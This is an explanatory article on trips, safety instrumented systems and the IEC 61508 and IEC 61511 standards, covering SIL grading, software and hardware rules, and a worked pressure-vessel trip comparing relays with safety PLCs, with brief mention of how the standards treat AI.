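# Hardwired trips and programmable safety functions in process industry standards, and whether they offer a model for AI components

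## What trips, control systems and safety instrumented systems are

A trip is an automatic action that takes an industrial process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a set limit. Chemical plants, refineries, gas terminals and paper mills all use trips. For example, a trip may stop a pump when flow is low, cut off a burner's fuel when the flame goes out, or shut a valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. Trip logic used to consist of relays and wires, but in a modern plant it is often a computer program. Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, set the conditions under which a program may carry out a trip and limit how much protection a plant may claim for it. Engineers who accept the standards still disagree about whether some trips should stay free of software. The same rules are now a possible model for AI components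 in plants.

### A pressure vessel and its trip

*Safety Life Cycle per IEC / ISA 61511* (Goteti, 2020), a set of training slides from the automation company Honeywell, uses the example of a vessel, V-1, with a maximum working pressure of 5 bar. A controller, PIC-1, holds the pressure at 3 bar by moving a control valve. This loop is part of the basic process control system (BPCS), which keeps the plant running as intended and performs no safety function. If the control valve sticks open, the pressure rises, and at 3.5 bar an alarm alerts the operator. At 3.75 bar a trip, PSHH-1, closes a shut-off valve, ESDV-1. If the pressure still reaches 4 bar, a mechanical relief valve opens and vents the vessel. If the relief valve also fails, the vessel may rupture, which in this scenario causes a major fire and one death.

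The trip has three parts. A pressure transmitter, PT-2, measures the pressure and sends a signal to the logic solver, which compares the signal with the limit of 3.75 bar. As long as the pressure stays below the limit, the logic solver feeds current to a small solenoid valve. In the usual arrangement, the solenoid valve lets compressed air into the actuator of ESDV-1, and the air holds ESDV-1 open against a spring. When the pressure passes 3.75 bar, the logic solver cuts the current, the solenoid valve releases the air, and the spring closes ESDV-1.

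The sensor, logic solver and final element (here the valve and its solenoid) together form a safety instrumented system (SIS). The single protective action they carry out, "close ESDV-1 on high pressure in V-1", is a safety instrumented function (SIF). One SIS often performs many SIFs, with dozens of sensors and valves sharing a logic solver. The relief valve protects the same vessel but is not part of the SIS because it has no instruments. It is still a protection layer, the general term for any independent means of preventing or limiting a hazardous event.

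The first edition of IEC 61511-1, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009) reproduces unchanged, requires two more features unless a plant's written safety requirements specify otherwise. Once the SIS has brought the process to a safe state, it must keep the process there until someone starts a reset. Operators must also have a manual way to operate the final elements, such as an emergency stop button, that does not go through the logic solver.

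ESDV-1 is a de-energize-to-trip valve, which means it needs current to stay open and the trip works by cutting that current. A power cut, a severed cable or a blown fuse therefore shuts the plant down safely, just as a real high pressure would. The drawback is that the plant occasionally shuts down when nothing is wrong, so the standard requires designers to specify the highest spurious trip rate they can accept. Some equipment, such as a fire-water pump, cannot work this way because it needs power to do its job. For any subsystem that does not go to the safe state on loss of power, the standard requires a way to detect a broken circuit, a way to detect the power loss, and a backup supply such as a battery. De-energizing also does not protect against mechanical faults such as a valve stem seized in the open position, which will stay there with or without current in the solenoid.

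### Relays, solid-state logic and safety PLCs

The description of PSHH-1 so far applies whatever technology the logic solver uses. IEC 61511 recognises three electrical technologies for logic solvers and, according to a note to its definition of an SIS, an SIS may or may not include software.

The oldest is the electromechanical relay, a switch that a coil holds closed. For PSHH-1, one relay contact in the solenoid's supply circuit would be enough. High pressure de-energizes the relay, the contact opens, and the solenoid loses its current. The second is non-programmable solid-state logic, in which electronic circuits replace the moving contacts but the wiring between them still determines what they do. A trip built either way is a hardwired trip, and changing its logic means changing the hardware.

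The third is the programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeatedly reads its inputs, runs a program and sets its outputs. A safety PLC is a version built for trips, with extensive self-testing and often with duplicate or triplicate processors. One common safeguard is the watchdog, a timer that the program must keep resetting. If the program hangs, the timer runs out, and the watchdog can cut the power to a group of safety outputs. The de-energize-to-trip valve then trips, as it would in a power failure.

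According to *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a teaching compendium from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, relays did this work until the 1980s. When PLCs arrived, many automation and safety engineers doubted that they should be used in trips. Engineers knew relay circuits well and found them comparatively easy to understand and verify, but a software fault could go unnoticed for years until a rare operating condition triggered it. Programs were also easier to change than wiring, so an update might introduce a new fault. And engineers had not yet agreed on how to develop safety-critical software.

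Plants adopted safety PLCs mostly because they could do things relays could not. A relay contact that has welded shut goes unnoticed until someone tests the circuit or the plant needs the trip. A safety PLC can run diagnostics on itself and its field devices, raise an alarm, and log how quickly each function responded. It also scales to large and complex operations, whose shutdown logic Lundteigen considers nearly impossible to build from conventional wiring. Remote operation needs digital systems in any case.

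The early objection about missing development methods has lost most of its force, since IEC 61508 was largely an answer to it. The objection about hidden faults is harder to dismiss, because these faults behave quite differently from wear in a relay. It also applies to devices outside the logic solver. Modern "smart" transmitters and valve positioners contain microprocessors, and IEC 61511 lists them among programmable electronics, so a plant can keep its relays and still have software in its trips.

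### Random and systematic failure

The standards divide all failures into two kinds. A random hardware failure comes from wear or chance breakdown, such as a burnt-out coil, a dried-up capacitor or a cracked spring. Nobody can predict when a given component will fail, but across many components failures occur at a predictable rate, which engineers can use in calculations. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design, manufacture, code or procedure. It recurs whenever its conditions recur, and only a change to the design or the procedure removes it. If an engineer mistakenly enters PSHH-1's limit as 37.5 bar, the trip will fail on every high-pressure event until someone corrects the limit. Installing a new logic solver with the same setting would not fix the error.

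Software has only the second kind, because a program does not corrode or fatigue. Given the same inputs and internal state, it produces the same output ten years later, so if it fails to trip, the fault was already there when it was loaded. The memory chip holding the program can fail at random, but that is a hardware failure. The standard's note on the software life cycle says that people can modify software but cannot maintain it.

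Fitting a second, identical channel is a good defence against a burnt-out coil, since two coils seldom burn out together, but it doesn't protect against a programming error, because two PLCs running the same program will produce the same error at the same moment. Programming errors also have no obvious failure rate to put into a calculation. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, engineers can quantify failure rates from random hardware failures, but systematic failures "cannot be statistically quantified", since nobody can easily predict the events that lead to them.

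Hardwired trips can still fail systematically. A technician can connect two wires to the wrong terminals, and a process engineer can choose the wrong limit for a relay as easily as for a PLC. Their advantage is that they have no program that could contain faults, and a simple trip is small enough for a person to check completely.

### Safety integrity levels

The reliability a SIF needs depends on the hazard. The standards express it as a safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1, the least strict, to SIL 4, the strictest. Each level is a numerical range, expressed in two forms because SIFs work in two ways.

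PSHH-1 works in demand mode, meaning that it stays idle until something else goes wrong. Each time it has to act is called a demand. The measure of its reliability is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average chance that it fails to work when a demand occurs. It reduces the frequency of the accident by a factor of 1/PFD, called the risk reduction factor.

| SIL (demand mode) | PFD | Risk reduction factor |
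|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A function in continuous mode must act all the time to prevent the hazard, so a dangerous failure can lead to an accident with no other fault in the plant. Many railway signalling and machinery functions work this way, but such functions are rare in the process industries. A probability of dangerous failure per demand would mean little for a function in continuous mode, so the standard uses a rate of dangerous failure instead.

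| SIL (continuous mode) | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A simple approximation connects the two tables. Dangerous faults in an idle trip can stay hidden. PT-2 might freeze at 3 bar, for example, and still look normal, so plants run proof tests to find such faults. If a single device develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate of λ per hour and technicians test it every T hours, a fault goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, and the PFD is roughly λT/2. With λ at 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and a test every year (8,760 hours), the PFD is about 0.0022, in the middle of SIL 2. Testing every five years instead raises the PFD to about 0.011, which is only SIL 1. In the continuous table, the same λ is SIL 2. When demands arrive more than once a year, the standard advises using the continuous criteria even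 for a trip, because the accident rate can never exceed the rate at which the trip fails dangerously.

The SIL applies to the whole function, from sensor to valve. Suppose the transmitter in PSHH-1 has a PFD of 0.002, the logic solver 0.0005 and the valve 0.006. The function fails if any one of them fails, so its PFD is roughly the sum, about 0.0085, which is just low enough for SIL 2. A better logic solver would barely reduce this total, because the logic solver contributes only 0.0005 of it.

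For V-1, Goteti derives the required level by working backwards. The control loop fails about once in ten years. The company in the example tolerates a fatal accident of this type once in 100,000 years, so its protection layers must divide the frequency by 10,000. The relief valve fails on one demand in a hundred and supplies a factor of 100. The trip has to supply the other 100. Multiplied forwards, and with ignition assumed certain, this gives

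0.1 per year × 0.01 (trip fails) × 0.01 (relief valve fails) × 1 (ignition) = 0.00001 per year.

Goteti specifies the trip as SIL 2 with a risk reduction factor of 100. That is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and a strict reading of the standard's table puts it in SIL 1, so a designer would want some margin. The calculation leaves out the alarm at 3.5 bar because the alarm is a function of PIC-1, the controller whose failure starts the sequence.

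Multiplying like this is valid only if the layers fail independently. A common cause failure, in which a single cause disables two or more layers or channels together, can make the true frequency far higher than the product. The standard gives the example of fouling, where the deposit that plugs a relief valve may also plug the pressure sensor.

SIL 1 begins at a risk reduction factor of ten, which is also about the most a plant may claim for its BPCS without building it to the safety standard. IEC 61511 calls for avoiding single functions at SIL 4, the highest level, wherever reasonably practicable, because a plant would struggle to sustain that performance for decades. If the analysis results in a SIL 4 requirement, the designers should first consider changing the process or adding another layer of protection.

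The precision of the tables can mislead, because calculations like λT/2 cover only random hardware failure. Systems can also fail because of mistakes in design and code, and a note to the tables says that many of these causes "can only be assessed qualitatively". The standards deal with them through rules for how people specify, write and test the system, which become stricter as the SIL rises.

### The two standards and their current editions

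IEC 61508 is the generic standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry. It is used most directly by companies that make equipment and want to certify it for safety use. It first appeared in 1998 and has seven parts, of which the first four are mandatory for anyone claiming compliance. Committees in other fields have based their own standards on it, including IEC 62061 for machinery and IEC 61513 for nuclear plants.

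IEC 61511 is the process industry version of IEC 61508, for the people who design, integrate and operate an SIS. In the V-1 example, the manufacturer of the safety PLC follows IEC 61508 when it develops the processor boards and the operating software. The contractor who configures that PLC to close ESDV-1 at 3.75 bar and the plant owner who tests the trip every year both follow IEC 61511. If the contractor wrote the logic in a general-purpose language such as C, that work would fall under the software part of IEC 61508.

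Both standards are performance-based, meaning they set a target and require evidence that the design meets it. A prescriptive code would instead name the device to install. Neither standard contains a general rule that a given trip must use relays or a PLC. National law takes precedence where it is stricter.

As of December 2026, the current edition of IEC 61511-1 is still that of 2016, with an amendment from 2017. IEC (2026) lists that version in the current set of IEC 61511 documents, dated 13 February 2026. For IEC 61508, designers and certifiers still work from the second edition, which IEC (2010) issued in April 2010. Genorma's catalogue entry for the general part of the third edition, *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, shows that the final vote closed on 13 November 2026 with the document still in development. Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3* gives the same status for the software part. The 61508 Association,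 whose members help to write the standards, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new edition will be the first to clarify where artificial intelligence stands in the standard's scope.

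## How the standards admit software into safety functions

IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 let a program carry out a trip if its developers worked with enough rigour and the hardware it runs on detects or tolerates enough faults. Both requirements get stricter as the SIL rises. The argument for this approach is that people make fewer programming mistakes, and catch more of them, when they write down exactly what the trip must do, use simple languages, and have someone else check the result. Relay circuits depend on the same kind of discipline, so an engineer who rejects all software has to explain why that discipline is good enough for a wiring diagram but not for a program. Critics dispute whether the approach achieves the failure rates in the SIL tables, but the requirements are quite concrete.

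### Techniques graded by SIL

IEC 61508-3, the software part of the generic standard, contains tables of techniques for each stage of development, with a recommendation for each SIL. Lundteigen explains the codes. "Highly recommended" (HR) means a developer who leaves the technique out must explain why. "Recommended" (R) means the developer may pick a comparable technique without giving a reason. A dash means there is no recommendation for or against the technique, and "not recommended" (NR) means the standard advises against it.

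The rows below show how the grading works. The first two come from a software table and the third from a hardware design table, all in Lundteigen's adaptation. The last row, on who may assess the work, comes from The 61508 Association's guide for assessors, *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* (2015).

| Measure | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
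| Strongly typed programming language | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Systematic checks on error-prone language features | – | – | HR | HR |
| Formal (mathematical) methods | – | R | R | R |
| Assessment by an independent person only | HR | HR | NR | NR |

A strongly typed language lets the compiler reject a program that, for example, uses a pressure reading where a valve position belongs. This protection takes little effort, so the standard recommends it at every level. Checking the whole program for risky constructs takes more work, and the standard strongly recommends it only at SIL 3 and above.

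A developer may still use a measure marked NR, but must write down the reasons during safety planning and get the assessor to agree. Suppose a company builds a SIL 3 logic solver and wants a single engineer from outside the project to assess it. At SIL 3 the assessor should come from a separate department or, if the design is complex or novel, a separate organisation. The company can still propose the single engineer, but it must justify the choice in writing to people who may reject it. Fault correction by artificial intelligence is one of the few techniques that the software tables mark NR.

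An annex to IEC 61508-3 adds a scale for how thoroughly developers should apply each technique. At the lowest level of rigour, they have few or no objective criteria for when the work is good enough. A tester of the program behind PSHH-1, the high-pressure trip on vessel V-1, might try pressures that seem sensible. At the middle level, the tester has a criterion, such as exercising every branch of the code, which a tool can check. At the highest level, the developer gives a systematic argument, for example a mathematical proof that no pressure reading above 3.75 bar leaves the solenoid energized.

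The annex, which is not mandatory, suggests the lowest level of rigour for SIL 1 and SIL 2, the middle level where available for SIL 3, and the highest available level for SIL 4. Moving from SIL 1 to SIL 2 therefore cuts the allowed PFD by a factor of ten without raising the suggested rigour, so any extra confidence has to come from a longer list of techniques. The 61508 Association left SIL 3 out of the first edition of its guide and added it after experience with the method, on conditions such as independent oversight of the certifier. The guide still does not fully cover SIL 4.

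### Systematic capability

Since its 2010 edition, IEC 61508 has expressed the result of this work as a systematic capability, from SC 1 to SC 4. An SC 2 rating means there is enough confidence that a logic solver is free of systematic faults to use it in a SIL 2 function, provided that the user follows its safety manual. If a contractor configures the solver in a way that the manual forbids, the rating no longer applies.

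A SIL and an SC are easy to confuse. PSHH-1 as a whole needs SIL 2, and one of its elements, the logic solver, offers SC 2 or SC 3. Suppliers often speak of a "SIL 3 PLC", which strictly means a PLC suitable for SIL 3 functions. According to Genorma's entry for the coming third edition of IEC 61508-3, the revision clarifies the difference between SIL and SC.

A manufacturer can reach a given SC by developing the element under the graded tables from the start, by showing that an existing element is proven in use, or, for existing software, by assembling the missing evidence afterwards. The rules for reusing existing software have so far been in a separate specification. The third edition moves them into the main text and extends them to SC 3 and SC 4.

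A designer can also combine two elements so that the pair may count as one level higher than each alone. The two must be sufficiently independent, and the trip must fail only when both have a systematic fault at the same time. For example, two SC 2 logic solvers from different makers, with different programs, may together count as SC 3 if each can close ESDV-1. Two copies of the same PLC would not raise the level. The designer can take this step only once, so a third SC 2 logic solver does not raise the total to SC 4.

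The corresponding rule for random hardware failure is less strict. In Lundteigen's example, a subsystem has three parallel channels, the best of which qualifies for SIL 2 alone. Each spare channel adds a level, so the hardware limits permit SIL 4 for the subsystem. Engineers can estimate how often three independent components will fail together, but not how often separate programmers will make the same mistake. Some mistakes also come from the specification that all the programmers use. If the specification for PSHH-1 wrongly gives the limit as 37.5 bar, two separate teams will both program that limit.

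IEC 61511 adopted systematic capability (SC) in its 2016 edition. Generowicz (2016), in *Functional safety: the next edition of IEC 61511*, explains the change by pointing to problems that recur in accident reports: bypassed safeguards, poorly maintained equipment, uncontrolled modifications and missing documents. He writes that plant owners in particular had largely ignored the management side of the standard. An SC certificate for a logic solver covers none of these failures. The 2016 edition has separate requirements intended to address them, covering competence, bypasses and periodic assessment during operation.

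### Less credit for complex hardware

The computer that runs the program can also break down. IEC 61508-2, the hardware part, therefore sets a minimum hardware fault tolerance, which is the number of dangerous faults a subsystem can have and still perform its function. A single valve has a fault tolerance of zero. Two valves in series have a fault tolerance of one, because either can stop the flow, and so do three transmitters that trip the plant when any two agree.

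The fault tolerance rules require spare hardware as well as a PFD calculation because the calculation depends on failure rates that may be wrong. If the assumed rates are too low, the calculated PFD will be too low as well, and the spare hardware limits the consequences of that error.

How much fault tolerance a subsystem needs depends partly on its type. An element is type A if engineers know all the ways its components can fail, can predict how it behaves when they do, and have enough failure data. Otherwise, it is type B. Relays, switches and valves are generally type A. A PLC is usually type B because nobody can list every way a processor might fail. Smart transmitters are usually type B too.

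The other input is the safe failure fraction (SFF), the share of an element's failures that either force a trip or show up in diagnostics:

SFF = (λS + λDD) / (λS + λDD + λDU)

Here λS is the rate of safe failures, λDD the rate of dangerous failures that diagnostics detect, and λDU the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden. If 100 failures in a device include 40 that cause a spurious trip, 35 dangerous ones that diagnostics detect, and 25 dangerous ones that stay hidden, the SFF is 75%. A detected failure counts only if the plant can repair it or shut down in time.

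Route 1H is the IEC 61508 method based on element type and SFF. The table gives the highest SIL that Route 1H allows for a single element and for a pair with a fault tolerance of one.

| SFF | Type A, single | Type B, single | Type A, pair | Type B, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | SIL 1 | Not allowed | SIL 2 | SIL 1 |
| 60% to 90% | SIL 2 | SIL 1 | SIL 3 | SIL 2 |
| 90% to 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 2 | SIL 4 | SIL 3 |
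| Above 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

With an SFF of 75%, a single simple device is good enough for SIL 2, but a single complex device only for SIL 1. Complex devices are limited to one level below simple ones up to an SFF of 99%. Above 99% the limits are the same, so a manufacturer can make up the difference with very good diagnostics.

A device can raise its SFF by failing safely more often. Suppose a valve has 55 safe failures for every 45 hidden dangerous ones. Its SFF is 55%, and a SIL 3 function needs three such valves in series. Another design has the same 45 dangerous failures but 70 safe ones. Its SFF is 61%, and two valves are enough, although each valve sticks open just as often as in the first design. The trade magazine PTQ (2024) reports that designers and manufacturers have always tried to show an SFF of at least 60% to avoid needing a third valve. According to O'Reilly's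 *The 2010 Version of IEC 61508*, the 2010 edition stressed that only failures that force a safe state count as safe, so manufacturers can no longer raise the SFF by counting failures that have no effect.

### Fault tolerance in the process standard

The first edition of IEC 61511-1 had its own rules for minimum fault tolerance, with one table for programmable logic solvers and another for sensors, valves and non-programmable logic solvers such as relays. The values below come from the Bureau of Indian Standards text.

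| SIL | Programmable, SFF below 60% | Programmable, SFF 60% to 90% | Programmable, SFF above 90% | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The values in the last column are starting points. A value rises by one if the device fails mainly in a dangerous way and diagnostics do not detect those failures. It falls by one if the plant has chosen the device for its record in earlier use, users can adjust only process settings such as the measuring range, and a password or jumper protects those settings.

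Under these requirements, how a PLC compares with a relay circuit depends on its diagnostics. A PLC with poor diagnostics needs one more spare channel than a relay circuit at every level. With an SFF between 60% and 90%, it needs the same number. Above 90%, it can need fewer than a relay circuit with no record of earlier use, and it needs the same number as one with a good record. A relay circuit can get credit for being simple and familiar, which a PLC can match only by detecting its own faults.

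In practice, valves made the requirement hard to meet. Actuated valves mostly fail by sticking, which is dangerous, and plants can seldom run continuous automatic diagnostics on them. For SIL 3, the required fault tolerance therefore rose from two to three, then fell back to two if the valves had a good record. A fault tolerance of two means three valves in series, which Generowicz considers impractical in many plants. The third valve adds cost and can itself shut the plant down needlessly. Most plants installed only two valves, which did not comply.

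The 2016 edition replaced both tables with a single short one and aligned it with Route 2H, an alternative in IEC 61508 that does not use the SFF. According to a summary by PR electronics, a maker of signal-conditioning devices, SIL 1 requires no fault tolerance in any mode, and SIL 2 requires none for trips with infrequent demands. SIL 2 with frequent demands or in continuous mode requires a fault tolerance of one, as does SIL 3, and SIL 4 requires two. Two valves are now enough for SIL 3. Designers may still use Route 1H.

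In return, the new edition requires better failure data, which must be credible, traceable and from similar devices in similar conditions. Derbyshire (2016), in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means*, welcomes this because he had seen reliability claims with no source. However, good data take time to collect. Lundteigen cites a figure from the certifier Exida, which suggests 30 million operating hours in at least ten applications as proof of a record in use. A thousand devices running continuously would need about 3.4 years to reach that.

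The newer text no longer has a separate table for programmable devices. It still requires that if users can program a device beyond fixed settings, its diagnostics must detect at least 60% of dangerous failures. The text also lets designers justify even less fault tolerance where extra hardware would make the process less safe overall, but only for subsystems without such devices.

### Restricted languages

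IEC 61511 sorts programming languages by how much freedom they give the user. In a fixed program language, the user can only adjust a few parameters, such as the range of a smart pressure transmitter. A limited variability language, such as ladder diagrams or function block diagrams, lets the user combine ready-made functions from a library. Full variability languages, such as C, Ada and Java, let a programmer write almost any program.

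A ladder diagram looks like a relay circuit on a screen. PSHH-1 needs little more than one rung, in which a contact that stays closed below 3.75 bar feeds a coil that keeps the solenoid energized. An instrument technician who has never written software can read it and compare it with the specification. The same pressure check takes only a few lines in C, but a fault elsewhere in the program can overwrite the memory that holds the limit, or trap the processor in a loop so that the check never runs. The tables in IEC 61508-3 list features that developers should avoid, such as pointers, recursion and unconditional jumps, and ladder diagrams generally have none of these.

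This difference explains how the two standards divide the work. The PLC's embedded software and library blocks are written in a full variability language, so their manufacturer must meet all the SIL-graded requirements of IEC 61508-3. For the contractor who connects the blocks, the software clause of IEC 61511, in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, sets the same requirements for SIL 1, SIL 2 and SIL 3. The more lenient treatment of ladder logic therefore depends on the manufacturer having met the stricter requirements. Ladder logic also doesn't prevent mistakes in the logic itself, since a programmer can enter a mistaken limit of 37.5 bar as easily in a ladder diagram as in C.

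Manufacturers often restore some of the grading. Lundteigen describes the safety manual for ABB's AC 800M controller, which allows function block diagrams up to SIL 3 but sequential function charts, a flow-chart language for step-by-step operations, only up to SIL 2. It also allows structured text, a text-based language closer to C, up to SIL 3, but without loops. The engineering software checks programs against such rules. Depending on the rule and the SIL, it allows a violation, shows a warning for the engineer to acknowledge, or blocks the program's download to the controller.

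The draft of the next edition of IEC 61508-3, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), develops the same idea in an annex. The annex gives separate guidance for systems with fixed, limited and open functionality, and within each category it distinguishes setting parameters from writing a program.

### When a good record is enough

IEC 61511 allows a plant to use a device that was not developed under IEC 61508 but has worked well for years. This is called "prior use". The evidence must cover the manufacturer's quality management, the exact version of the device, its performance in similar conditions, and the amount of operating experience. In the 2003 text, the language class limits what prior use can justify.

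| Language class | Typical device | Highest SIL with prior use |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | Smart pressure transmitter | SIL 3 |
| Limited variability | PLC with ladder logic | SIL 2 |
| Full variability | Logic solver programmed in C | None |

A smart transmitter does the same job in every plant, whether or not its signal goes to a safety function, so each year of service tests much the same code. Plants with the same model of PLC run different programs on it, so a new program may use a combination of functions that ten thousand trouble-free installations never exercised. A device's service history is little evidence about a program newly written in C, and the standard refers the designer to IEC 61508 regardless of that history.

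Even within these limits, a record alone is not always enough. A transmitter at SIL 3 and a PLC at SIL 2 both need a formal assessment and a safety manual. The PLC's assessor must also confirm a list of built-in measures, including monitoring of the order in which the program runs, protection of the code against changes, plausibility checks on values, and tests in which engineers deliberately insert faults. The same list rules out artificial intelligence and dynamic reconfiguration. A general-purpose PLC that passes becomes a "safety configured" logic solver. Above SIL 2, the plant must buy a PLC developed under IEC 61508.

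The 2016 edition made prior use harder to sustain for any device containing software. Derbyshire explains that the plant must now record the revision number of each device it has chosen this way and justify the old evidence again whenever the device changes. This affects PLCs more than relays, because a PLC may get new firmware every year or two, while a relay may stay the same for decades. Even a bug fix that makes a product safer can weaken the evidence for it.

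### Why SIL 4 is a last resort

Most of these arguments do not apply at SIL 4. The 2003 text allows a single SIL 4 function only if the designers explicitly demonstrate, through analysis and testing, that it meets its target figure, or if they have both extensive operating experience with its components and enough hardware failure data to support that figure. At this level, prior use cannot replace development under IEC 61508, and IEC 61511 has no rules for the application program, which must also follow IEC 61508. Derbyshire confirms that the 2016 edition still excludes SIL 4 programming from its scope.

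Designers who instead split the risk reduction between several layers must still account for common cause failures. If V-1 needed a factor of 10,000 from its instruments, a designer might propose two separate SIL 2 trips, each with a PFD of 0.005. If they were fully independent, both would fail on 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025 of demands, a risk reduction factor of 40,000, which is in the SIL 4 range. But if 5% of failures have a cause that disables both trips at once, those add 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.00025, ten times the figure for independent failures. The total is then about 0.000275, and the risk reduction factor drops to roughly 3,600, which is in the SIL 3 range.

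The 2016 edition tightened the rules for such combinations. Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates*, which draws on the safety engineer Angela Summers, reports that when several instrumented safeguards protect against the same event, a plant must now check them for common cause and systematic failures. Generowicz notes that a new annex gives detailed guidance on the dependencies between these safeguards. The rules encourage designers to use layers that work on different principles. A relief valve or a stronger vessel shares few failure causes with a PLC, and a vessel rated above the highest pressure the process can reach needs no high-pressure trip.

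### PSHH-1 with relays and with a safety PLC

PSHH-1 has to meet SIL 2, and demands on it are infrequent. The harder hardware questions concern its transmitter PT-2 and valve ESDV-1, which stay the same whichever logic solver the designer picks. Lundteigen works through a similar SIL 2 pressure trip with a type B transmitter at an SFF of 85% and a type A valve at 62%. Under Route 1H one valve is enough, but a single transmitter qualifies only for SIL 1, so the designer has to add another. Under the 2016 table a single transmitter is enough if the plant has good field data for it. The 2003 table would have required a second valve if the first mostly fails by sticking, even with a good record.

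In the hardwired version, a non-programmable trip amplifier compares PT-2's signal with the limit, because a relay can only switch on or off. The amplifier holds a relay closed while the signal corresponds to less than 3.75 bar, and the relay contact feeds the solenoid. The amplifier and the relay are both simple enough to count as type A. At SIL 2, the 2003 table starts with a fault tolerance of one. This falls to zero, so that one channel is enough, if the circuit mostly fails towards a trip, has a good record and has a protected setting. In the current edition, the starting requirement is zero.

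This version has no application program, so the software clause does not apply. The designer still has to specify the trip, choose suitable components, check the drawings, and test the finished circuit from transmitter to valve. Errors are still possible. Transmitters such as PT-2 usually send between 4 and 20 milliamps, and a severed cable drops the current to zero. A trip amplifier that treats zero as a very low pressure will keep the valve open. The specification therefore has to require a trip when the signal falls below 4 milliamps, and the test has to include disconnecting the cable.

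The hardware rules are no harder to meet with a safety PLC than with a relay. The type B logic solver in Lundteigen's example has an SFF of 95%, so Route 1H and both editions of IEC 61511 allow a single channel at SIL 2. At an SFF of 85%, Route 1H and the table in the 2003 edition would each have required a second channel. Unlike the relay, the PLC therefore depends on its diagnostics to qualify with one channel.

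The extra work is producing evidence against systematic faults. Either the manufacturer must show, normally with a certificate, that the PLC and its embedded software have at least SC 2, or the plant must make the prior-use case and have it formally assessed. The contractor then writes a software specification. Following Lundteigen's examples, it might require the program to trip within 500 milliseconds of high pressure, go to a safe state on an invalid signal, and accept changes only from authorised staff. The invalid-signal requirement means that the program must handle the severed cable. Each requirement needs a matching test.

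Using a PLC also means considering the other functions it runs. If it handles a SIL 3 function for another vessel, the hardware and software that the two functions share must meet SIL 3, unless the designer can show that a fault in PSHH-1's logic cannot disturb the other function. Ordinary control functions on the same PLC raise the same problem, which is one reason to keep them elsewhere. A separate relay circuit for PSHH-1 avoids this problem because it handles no other functions.

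The PFD is nearly the same with a relay circuit as with a PLC. If the relay circuit develops hidden dangerous faults at 10⁻⁷ per hour and the PLC, because of its diagnostics, at 2 × 10⁻⁸, then with yearly testing the approximation λT/2 gives about 0.0004 for the relay circuit and 0.0001 for the PLC. Adding 0.002 for the transmitter and 0.006 for the valve gives totals of 0.0084 and 0.0081. Both are in SIL 2, and the valve accounts for most of each.

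For one vessel, the relay version meets the standard with much less documentation, and the PLC adds almost nothing to the calculated reliability. For a refinery with several hundred trips, the PLC may well be the better choice. One certificate covers the embedded software for all the trips on the same model of PLC, and the contractor can reuse tested library blocks, while electricians would have to wire and check every relay circuit separately.

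## Why ordinary control is kept apart and earns at most a factor of ten

IEC 61511 sets almost no requirements for the BPCS itself. Engineers can program PIC-1, the controller that holds vessel V-1 at 3 bar, in any language and retune it on any shift, without the graded techniques and formal assessments that a safety PLC needs. The standard therefore limits how reliable a plant may assume the BPCS to be, how much protection the plant may claim for it, and how much equipment it may share with the SIS.

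These limits matter most in a layer of protection analysis (LOPA), the type of calculation used for the earlier V-1 figures. The SIS has to supply whatever risk reduction the other layers do not, so overestimating the BPCS's share leads to a weaker trip.

### The floor under the failure rate

Control failures are an important cause of demands on trips. The first edition of IEC 61511-1, in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, does not allow a plant to assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for a BPCS outside the standard. The 2016 edition, whose clauses on control systems Han reproduces in *BPCS Requirements*, keeps this limit and applies it to the BPCS as an "initiating source", meaning the cause of the event. That rate is one failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11.4 years. Most companies round it to 0.1 per year, the figure Goteti uses for PIC-1.

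The number is the upper limit of SIL 1 in the table for continuous mode. In its guidance to the first edition, IEC (2003) explains that any lower rate would fall inside that table. A plant that assumed one failure in 50 years for PIC-1 would in effect be claiming SIL 1 for a controller it had not built to SIL 1. The 2016 guidance bases the limit on systematic failures instead. It says a plant needs the standard's management system and techniques to reduce these failures enough to justify a better claim.

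Engineers often object to the figure. Ed Marszal heads the consultancy Kenexis and has worked on the American committee for the standard since 1994. He says in the firm's podcast that this clause probably draws more complaints than any other, and he agrees that the figure is pessimistic. If every loop failed dangerously once in ten years, a small plant with 100 loops would have about ten such failures a year, and he doubts that plants see that many.

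Marszal accepts the figure anyway, because plants control changes to the BPCS loosely. An operator can switch a loop to manual, so that it no longer responds to the process, without formal approval. Records of hardware failures do not include this, but the 2016 guidance counts operator error among the causes of BPCS failure. The figure is probably too high for hardware alone. Including human error narrows the gap, though he does not say by how much.

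The rule restricts only what a plant may assume. A company that wants a better figure for PIC-1 can design, test and manage it as a SIL 1 function in continuous mode.

### The factor of ten

A BPCS can also act as a protection layer. In another Kenexis episode, Marszal gives the example of a fired heater, a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes overheat and can burst, which in some refinery units releases high-pressure hydrogen into the flames. The SIS therefore cuts off the fuel when the flow is low. But restarting the heater means purging the firebox and relighting the burners, which can disrupt the units downstream.

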